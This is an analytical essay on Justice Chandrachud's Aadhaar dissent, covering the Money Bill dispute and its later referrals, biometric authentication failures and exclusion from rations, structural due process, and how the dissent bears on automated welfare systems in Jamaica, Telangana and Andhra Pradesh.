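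Chandrachud compared the 2010 bill with the 2016 Act and found the same framework in both. The bill had provided for enrolment, a central repository, an authority to run it, rules on disclosure and a list of offences, but it had no equivalent of Section 7. This weakens the argument that everything else in the Act is incidental to Section 7, since the government had drafted most of the rest years earlier without it. The Act also still allowed people to use the number "for any purpose", so identification remained one of its aims, even if a defender could argue that Section 7 had changed the bill's purpose to the delivery of welfare.

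Chandrachud called the use of the Money Bill procedure a "fraud on the Constitution". In Indian law this phrase means using a constitutional power to get around a limit that the Constitution imposes, not criminal deceit. He compared Money Bills to ordinances, the temporary laws that a government can issue without Parliament. In 2017 seven judges had held that the power to issue ordinances is an exception to normal lawmaking and that governments must keep to its conditions, and he thought the same of Money Bills. He also considered the two-house system part of the Constitution's "basic structure", the features that Parliament cannot remove even by constitutional amendment. He wrote that a ruling party without a majority in the Rajya Sabha had to negotiate with it and could not resort to "the simple expedient of ignoring it".

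This ground was enough to decide the case, but Chandrachud explained that he considered the others because Parliament could have cured the defect by passing the same text again as an ordinary bill. He wanted to set out what a valid law would need to contain.

### The majority's reply

Sikri held that Section 7 was the core of the Act, that it had the elements of a Money Bill, and that the other provisions were incidental to it. Bhushan agreed that the Speaker had certified the bill correctly. This reasoning makes some sense, because a government that wants to pay benefits only to people it has identified must enrol them, set up a body to run the system and punish those who tamper with it.

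Clause (g) covers provisions incidental to the six listed matters, but the majority asked whether the provisions were incidental to Section 7. The majority's answer also fits Section 57 badly, because the state can pay welfare without private companies using Aadhaar. Striking out the private use did not solve this problem, since the section was in the bill when the Speaker certified it.

### Later doubts and a second dissent

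On 13 November 2019, a different five-judge bench, which again included Chandrachud, considered the majority's reasoning in *Rojer Mathew v. South Indian Bank*. The case concerned the Finance Act of 2017, which the government had passed as a Money Bill although Part XIV reorganised India's tribunals and changed how their members were appointed. Chief Justice Ranjan Gogoi wrote that the Aadhaar majority "did not substantially discuss" the effect of the word "only" and gave little guidance on what should happen when some provisions of a Money Bill fall outside Article 110. He called its reading of the Act "arguably liberal". These passages appear in the Supreme Court of India's *Beghar Foundation versus Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Retd.)* (2021).

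Gogoi said that he was not expressing a final opinion, and a bench of five could not overrule another bench of five. The judges therefore referred the question to a larger bench. They did hold that nobody could any longer rely on the two rulings that had put the Speaker's certificate beyond review. How closely a court should review the certificate remains open. Deepak Gupta, who also sat in *Rojer Mathew*, thought that the Speaker's view must prevail whenever two views are possible. Under that standard, the Aadhaar Act might survive even if most judges preferred Chandrachud's interpretation. Chandrachud concluded that Part XIV could not validly have passed as a Money Bill, but he agreed to the referral.

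By then seven petitions were asking the Court to review the Aadhaar ruling itself, and all of them raised the Money Bill question. On 11 January 2021 five judges dismissed them by four to one without an open hearing. The majority explained briefly that a later change in the law, or a later decision by an equal or larger bench, is not in itself a ground for review. Without such a rule, losing parties could reopen old cases whenever the law changed.

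Chandrachud dissented again. He accepted that a later ruling should not disturb a judgment that had become final, but these petitions had been pending since before *Rojer Mathew*. He wanted the Court to keep them pending until the larger bench decided. That seems the better course, since the Act would have stayed in force in the meantime and waiting would have done the government little harm. Because the petitions were dismissed, the 2018 ruling would not automatically be reopened if the larger bench adopted Chandrachud's reading. Opponents of Aadhaar would probably have to bring a new challenge.

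### The bench of seven

Chandrachud became Chief Justice in November 2022, which gave him the power to choose the larger bench's judges and set a hearing date. In May 2023 he said he would consider a request to do so, and that October the Court listed the case for procedural directions, according to headlines on Bar and Bench's *Money Bills* page. Supreme Court Observer's *Tribunals and the Finance Act* lists a seven-judge bench headed by Chandrachud. In August 2024 The Hindu (2024) still expected a hearing "in the coming weeks". He retired that November with the question undecided.

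Chandrachud bears some responsibility for this delay in the Money Bill case, since he had insisted in 2021 that the larger bench's decision mattered so much. But a dispute over sales tax in Odisha, which had been waiting for a seven-judge bench since 1999, also stalled. It was listed for April 2024 and the Court did not reach it either, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Seven-judge Bench to hear arguments from 22 September 2026*.

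Four of the seven judges named for the Money Bill case have since retired, so it will need a new bench. In August 2026 Chief Justice Surya Kant fixed dates for two other seven-judge cases, the Odisha dispute and one on the privileges of state legislatures (The Pioneer, *7-judge SC bench to hear issue concerning legislative privileges on Oct 6*, 2026). He also suggested using afternoons to work through the backlog (Roy, *Supreme Court moots dedicated afternoon slot to hear long-pending Constitution Bench matters*). Supreme Court Observer still listed the Money Bill case as pending in mid-2026, and in November it counted 35 unresolved references to larger benches.

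Other cases have had to proceed without an answer. The government also used Money Bills to amend India's money-laundering law. In August 2025 its lawyer told the Court that an earlier bench had not ruled on that issue because seven judges were due to decide it (Live Law's *PMLA Review Hearing Live Updates From Supreme Court* (2025)).

In 2026 the government used the Money Bill procedure for a bill that raises the number of Supreme Court judges from 33 to 37, not counting the Chief Justice, and replaces an ordinance of 16 May. Patel and Luthra, in *Money bill or constitutional shortcut*, supported the increase but questioned the procedure. The government has a better argument here than it had for Aadhaar. Judges' salaries are charged on the Consolidated Fund, so adding four judges increases charged expenditure, which Article 110(1)(e) expressly covers. The argument is still open to doubt on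 Chandrachud's strict reading, because a court could regard the size of the Supreme Court as the bill's subject and the extra salaries as a consequence.

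## Biometric errors, automated decisions and how the dissent is read in debates on AI

In paragraphs 257 to 270 of his dissent, Chandrachud also objected that Aadhaar would sometimes fail to recognise people, and that some of them would go without food as a result. This objection did not depend on who could see the data.

### Why a match can fail

Two scans of the same finger are never identical, because the finger lands at a different angle or has become dry or worn, so software can't check for an exact match as it would with a password. Instead, it reduces each scan to a template of distinctive points, scores how closely two templates agree and accepts the match if the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold stops more impostors but also turns away more genuine cardholders.

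Chandrachud relied on a 2010 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, which described biometric systems as "inherently probabilistic". The report warned that age, disease and manual work can change a person's biometrics, and that people who cannot use such a system may lose benefits. UIDAI's own 2010 strategy paper listed hard-to-record fingerprints among the risks, and in 2011 a parliamentary committee noted that a failure rate of up to 15% was expected because so many Indians do manual labour.

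A ration shop has other ways to fail. Chandrachud took from the economist Jean Drèze and other researchers a list of five things that must work before the dealer hands over any grain:

1. The ration database must hold the cardholder's correct Aadhaar number.
2. The shop's point-of-sale machine must work.
3. The machine must have an internet connection.
4. The remote servers must respond.
5. The software must recognise the fingerprint.

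If each of these worked 98% of the time, independently of the others, all five would work at once only about 90% of the time. Fingerprint accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how many people get their grain. Any one person listed on the ration card can authenticate for the household, which helps a large family more than a widow living alone.

### Failed matches and lost rations

In his dissent, Chandrachud quoted the government's Economic Survey of 2016–17, which estimated authentication failure rates of 49% for Jharkhand, 37% for Rajasthan and 6% for Gujarat. It is unclear from the quoted passage whether these are percentages of attempts or of people, and they differ so much between states that they may not measure the same thing. He nevertheless concluded from them that millions of eligible people had lost benefits.

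The figures cannot support that conclusion by themselves, because a failure rate can overstate or understate exclusion. A woman whose first scan fails may succeed on the third try, or send her son instead. A government memorandum of December 2017 also allowed officials to provide benefits without online authentication and record them in a register. Other people lose benefits without using a fingerprint reader at all. The economist Reetika Khera reported that officials in Jharkhand had removed pensioners from the rolls for not completing the paperwork to link their Aadhaar numbers.

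Surveys of what people received are better evidence, though the ones Chandrachud cited were small. In May 2015, 22% of ration beneficiaries in Andhra Pradesh did not collect their grain, and the state commissioned a study of five shops in three districts. Half of the beneficiaries in the surveyed areas could not get their rations, mostly because their fingerprints did not match or the dealer could not work the machine. The study's title refers to "Left Over Beneficiaries", which suggests that the surveyors sought out people who had missed their rations. If so, and if the five shops were typical, about half of the 22%, or roughly one in ten of all beneficiaries, lost grain this way.

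A survey of 80 households in Hyderabad found that authentication failures had excluded 10% of them. It also found that 89% had received their full rations at the correct price before biometric checks began, so the checks had little fraud to prevent there. In Ranchi district in Jharkhand, 16 of 100 pensioners surveyed in February 2017 were not receiving their pensions because of problems with Aadhaar. These surveys don't establish a national rate, but they show that exclusion was common in some places. Chandrachud did not think he needed one, because in his view no failure rate was acceptable where food was at stake.

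### The majority's 0.232%

Sikri used a much lower figure. UIDAI claimed that its biometrics were 99.76% accurate, and he took the failure rate to be 0.232%. In the part of his opinion that The Wire reproduced, he reasoned that abandoning Aadhaar would make 99.76% of beneficiaries suffer over a problem that officials could fix. He thought the right remedy was to "plug the loopholes" with the other means of identification he had ordered. He added that some of the failures might have had nothing to do with welfare.

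The arithmetic is wrong because UIDAI's figure measured biometric accuracy, but Sikri treated it as the share of beneficiaries whom Aadhaar served successfully, which also depends on the other four items on Drèze's list. UIDAI had also given the Court far higher failure rates, 6% for fingerprints and 8.54% for irises, according to an article reposted as Chinmaya IAS's *The benefits being projected in Aadhaar’s name*. Not everyone who authenticates successfully would have lost their food without Aadhaar, since ration shops had managed without it before. Even a failure rate of 0.232% would mean about 232,000 failures a day at the current 100 million daily authentications, though many of those people would succeed on another attempt.

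Sikri's remedy is more persuasive than his numbers. If every shop reliably offered another way to prove identity, nobody would go hungry because of a failed scan. But the remedy works only if the dealer offers the alternative, and someone who depends on the dealer for food is badly placed to insist on it. In The India Forum's *Rights in the Aadhaar Machine* (2025), the lawyer John Simte objected that the majority had accepted official assurances at face value and had set aside the studies of exclusion as "disputed questions of fact".

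Much stronger evidence came later, from Jharkhand. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied the introduction of stricter biometric requirements into the ration system. They combined a large randomised experiment with natural experiments, in which researchers study changes they did not assign. Corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. The majority had dismissed exclusion as an "unproven plea", which is no longer a reasonable description after this study.

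The study also gives the majority some support, because it found that the reforms reduced corruption. But in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India, Drèze and his co-authors argued that summaries of the research wrongly suggested there was experimental evidence that biometric authentication reduced leakage. If they are right, the evidence for the fall in corruption comes from the natural experiments, where other causes are harder to rule out.

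The same economists studied the ration cards that Jharkhand cancelled between 2016 and 2018 as belonging to "ghost beneficiaries". Close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households, The Wire reported. This finding matters for the argument about necessity as well as for exclusion. Khera had warned that the government counted any drop in welfare spending as "savings", even when real people had dropped off the lists. If seven in eight of the cancelled cards were genuine, the number of cancellations is a very poor measure of fraud.

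### Structural due process

Chandrachud summed up his view in one sentence: "Dignity and rights of individuals cannot be based on algorithms or probabilities." Taken literally, this would rule out almost any way of running a welfare scheme, because clerks also make mistakes when they compare faces with photographs, and paper ration cards can be lost or forged.

His idea of structural due process is easier to defend. Due process usually requires the state to treat a person fairly, for instance by giving notice and a hearing, before it takes something away. Chandrachud applied this requirement to the design of the whole programme, and derived it from the constitutional guarantees of equality (Article 14) and of life and liberty (Article 21). On his account, benefits must reach eligible people on time, through procedures that both they and the officials can manage. The technology must suit the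 connections, equipment and level of literacy in every area where the state uses it. The state, not the recipient, must make sure the benefit arrives.

Ordinary due process lets a woman complain after the dealer has turned her away, but structural due process would have required the state to check the village's internet connection before it installed the machine. Chandrachud criticised the government for failing to plan ahead in this way. In a memorandum of December 2017, years after officials had begun using biometrics, it proposed iris scanners and offline methods as fallbacks. He thought such problems had to be anticipated "when a project is on the drawing board".

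He did not explain how much testing would be enough, or how a court should judge a scheme that feeds more people overall but excludes some who were fed before. The second question applies to the Jharkhand reforms. Under his statement that no failure rate is acceptable, the reforms would be unacceptable, but so would the older system if fraud left people hungry. The principle is most useful as a rule about who should bear the harm from a mistake. A state could follow it and still use fingerprints, as long as nobody's food depended on them.

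Chandrachud also drew on *Automating Inequality* (2018), Virginia Eubanks's book about automated welfare systems in the United States. She described three:

- In Indiana, a new system treated any mistake on an application as a "failure to cooperate", and the state denied a million applications for health care, food stamps and cash benefits in three years.
- In Los Angeles, an algorithm ranks homeless people by vulnerability to decide who gets scarce housing.
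- In Pittsburgh, child services use a statistical model to predict which children may suffer abuse or neglect.

Eubanks argued that such tools act as "a gatekeeper, not a facilitator". Indiana is the closest parallel to Aadhaar, because people lost benefits over procedural errors. The other two systems do something different from a fingerprint check, which has a correct answer because the person either is or is not the cardholder. When a system predicts that a child will suffer abuse, no one can check at the time whether it is right. Chandrachud did not pursue this difference. His discussion of exclusion covers algorithms and predictive models but does not use the term "artificial intelligence".

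### Jamaica and the "age of artificial intelligence"

In April 2019 the Supreme Court of Jamaica struck down the National Identification and Registration Act, which would have put the biometrics of every resident in a central database. Chief Justice Bryan Sykes compared the Indian opinions in detail, preferred Chandrachud's, and made the connection with AI explicit.

Sykes's first reason was that the government bears the burden of proof, as Chandrachud had also held. He thought the Indian majority had applied the proportionality test too loosely, and that the person claiming the right should win if the arguments were evenly balanced. He also adopted Chandrachud's demand for an independent authority to monitor compliance.

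Sykes's second reason was about what a state can learn by combining data. He wrote that algorithms "in the age of artificial intelligence" could generate facts about a person that nobody would otherwise know and that had nothing to do with identification. He thought Chandrachud had understood this and the majority had not. Sykes added the point about AI himself; the passages he quoted discuss biometrics and large automated systems. He also described self-learning machines as creating knowledge "without any programming", which is wrong, because engineers program the learning procedure and choose the data. His legal point requires only that software can use combined records to infer things the person never disclosed.

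Chandrachud had suggested in his dissent that collecting everyone's biometrics implies a presumption of guilt, which Sykes thought "overstated". His colleague David Batts was more enthusiastic about the dissent. Batts called Chandrachud's decision "so reflective of my own views" that he set it out at length, and he adopted the view that people should be able to choose how they identify themselves to the state.

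The Jamaican law was harsher than Aadhaar, which limits how much the case can show about India. Bhatia noted in *The Afterlife of the Aadhaar Dissent* that the law made refusing to enrol a crime, covered more information (including blood samples) and formally gave third parties access to the database. Even a judge who took the Indian majority's approach might have struck it down. Bhatia, who had worked on the petitioners' side in the Aadhaar case, found it all the more remarkable that the Jamaican judges still followed the dissent so closely.

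The dissent's influence is less clear in Kenya. Both sides in a 2019 challenge to the Huduma Namba identity scheme cited the Aadhaar case, according to The Week (2019). The government pointed to India's savings, and its opponents borrowed the arguments of Aadhaar's critics. Lawyers' use of the Indian dispute is much weaker evidence of the dissent's influence than two judges adopting its reasoning. Kenya has since replaced Huduma Namba with Maisha Namba, and in 2024 its High Court lifted an order that had halted the new scheme.

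### Few explicit links to AI

Most commentators have not read the dissent as a text about AI. Varin Sharma, in *Dissent in the Aadhaar Judgement*, discussed it as a guide to the future of Indian privacy law. The legal scholar Usha Ramanathan, a leading campaigner against UIDAI, told The Quint that Chandrachud had recognised that the state holds power over the people. A Mozilla policy post came closer to the AI debate. It described Aadhaar as perhaps India's largest "technology-driven decision system" and argued that the government should have opened it to outside audit and tested its technical claims before the rollout. Such demands are common in AI policy, but the post directed them at the project and the majority's ruling and did not draw them from the dissent.

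Simte's article applies most directly to a current AI technology. He read the dissent alongside *Pragya Prasun v. Union of India*, an April 2025 Supreme Court ruling on digital identity checks. Some of these checks required people to blink at a camera or line their face up with a template, which people with facial injuries or visual impairments could not do. The Court held that this violated their constitutional rights and issued 20 directions, including orders to keep paper-based options and to relax the rules on proving that a live person is present.

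Simte took from the dissent the idea that such systems assume a standard user and shut out people whose bodies differ. The parallel with worn fingerprints is close, and the 2025 judges blamed the design, as Chandrachud had. But Simte drew the comparison himself and did not claim that the judges had relied on the dissent. The judges also ordered changes to the checks without abolishing them, which is closer to Sikri's remedy than to Chandrachud's.

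### Samagra Vedika as a test

Samagra Vedika, the welfare software Telangana has used since 2016, is a harder test because it assesses eligibility as well as identity. According to Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024), it uses machine learning to decide whether records in different databases belong to the same person ("entity resolution"). Officials use the merged records to assess applicants and look for fraud and duplicates.

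Software that checks applicants against a vehicle register can mistake a poor applicant for a car owner with a similar name and address, and she then loses her ration card. Amnesty International described reports of such errors, drawing on a January 2024 Al Jazeera investigation. Telangana cancelled about two million ration cards from 2016 onwards, and in early 2024 it was using the same technology to issue new ones, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). Not all the cancellations were mistakes, but The Reporters' Collective found that thousands of poor people had lost their subsidised food because of faulty profiles, and that the state knew about the problem and did not fix it.

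Chandrachud's argument about structural due process fits this case almost exactly. People lost food through no fault of their own and had to get the error corrected themselves. At least five women went to the Telangana High Court, which found in November 2023 that two of them were eligible. The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* reports that they still had to wait for the state to issue new cards. Posidex, the company that runs the software, did not answer the reporters' questions.

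The case also shows a gap in the majority's remedy, because other proof of identity does not help a woman whom the system identified correctly but wrongly recorded as a car owner. She needs to know which record counted against her and how to challenge it.

The dissent has gaps here too. Chandrachud objected both to errors and to the common number that links databases, but these objections conflict in entity resolution. Software that compares names and addresses will sometimes merge two strangers' records. A correct Aadhaar number in every database would prevent many of those mistakes, but it would also make profiling easier. As Banerjee's criticism of the dissent implies, striking down Aadhaar would not have stopped Telangana from matching records by name.

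Chandrachud's discussion of exclusion also did not address how to set the matching threshold, or whether errors fall more heavily on groups who share common surnames or live at poorly recorded addresses. A cardholder knows at once that her fingerprint has failed, but someone rejected by a model may not know that a model was involved and so needs a right to an explanation. Chandrachud's account of structural due process does not spell out that right. His demand that a project be "accountable to the beneficiaries" could support it, but a later court would have to develop it.

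Telangana has since changed part of its method. It used a household survey to identify 668,000 eligible families for the ration cards it planned to issue in 2025, and arranged local meetings to hear objections, according to The Siasat Daily's *Telangana govt to begin ration card distribution from March 1*. These meetings are much closer to what Chandrachud wanted, because neighbours can point out an obvious mistake before anyone loses food.

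Automated checks have continued elsewhere in the state's welfare system. Officials now use AI to vet applicants for a housing scheme and link each applicant's Aadhaar number to several government databases, according to Hyderabad News Hunt's *Telangana targets one lakh Indiramma houses with AI-driven verification*. The article does not name Samagra Vedika, so this may be a different system, but it still joins records through the Aadhaar number, as Chandrachud feared. Telangana Today's *Facial recognition to be mandatory for pensioners, welfare scheme beneficiaries soon* (2025) reported that the state was also planning to make facial recognition compulsory for pensioners and other welfare recipients.

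Neighbouring Andhra Pradesh has worked with the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur on a system that goes beyond matching records. Rediff's *How IIT-Kanpur's AI System Can Revolutionise Welfare Delivery* (2026) describes a "Family Score" that uses existing government data to estimate which households need support, as a faster and cheaper alternative to surveys. This is closer to the Los Angeles ranking in Eubanks's book than to a fingerprint check. Refusing a benefit to a legally entitled family because of a low score would base a right on a probability, which Chandrachud rejected. His principle would give little reason to object if officials used a high score to find families whom the welfare system had missed.
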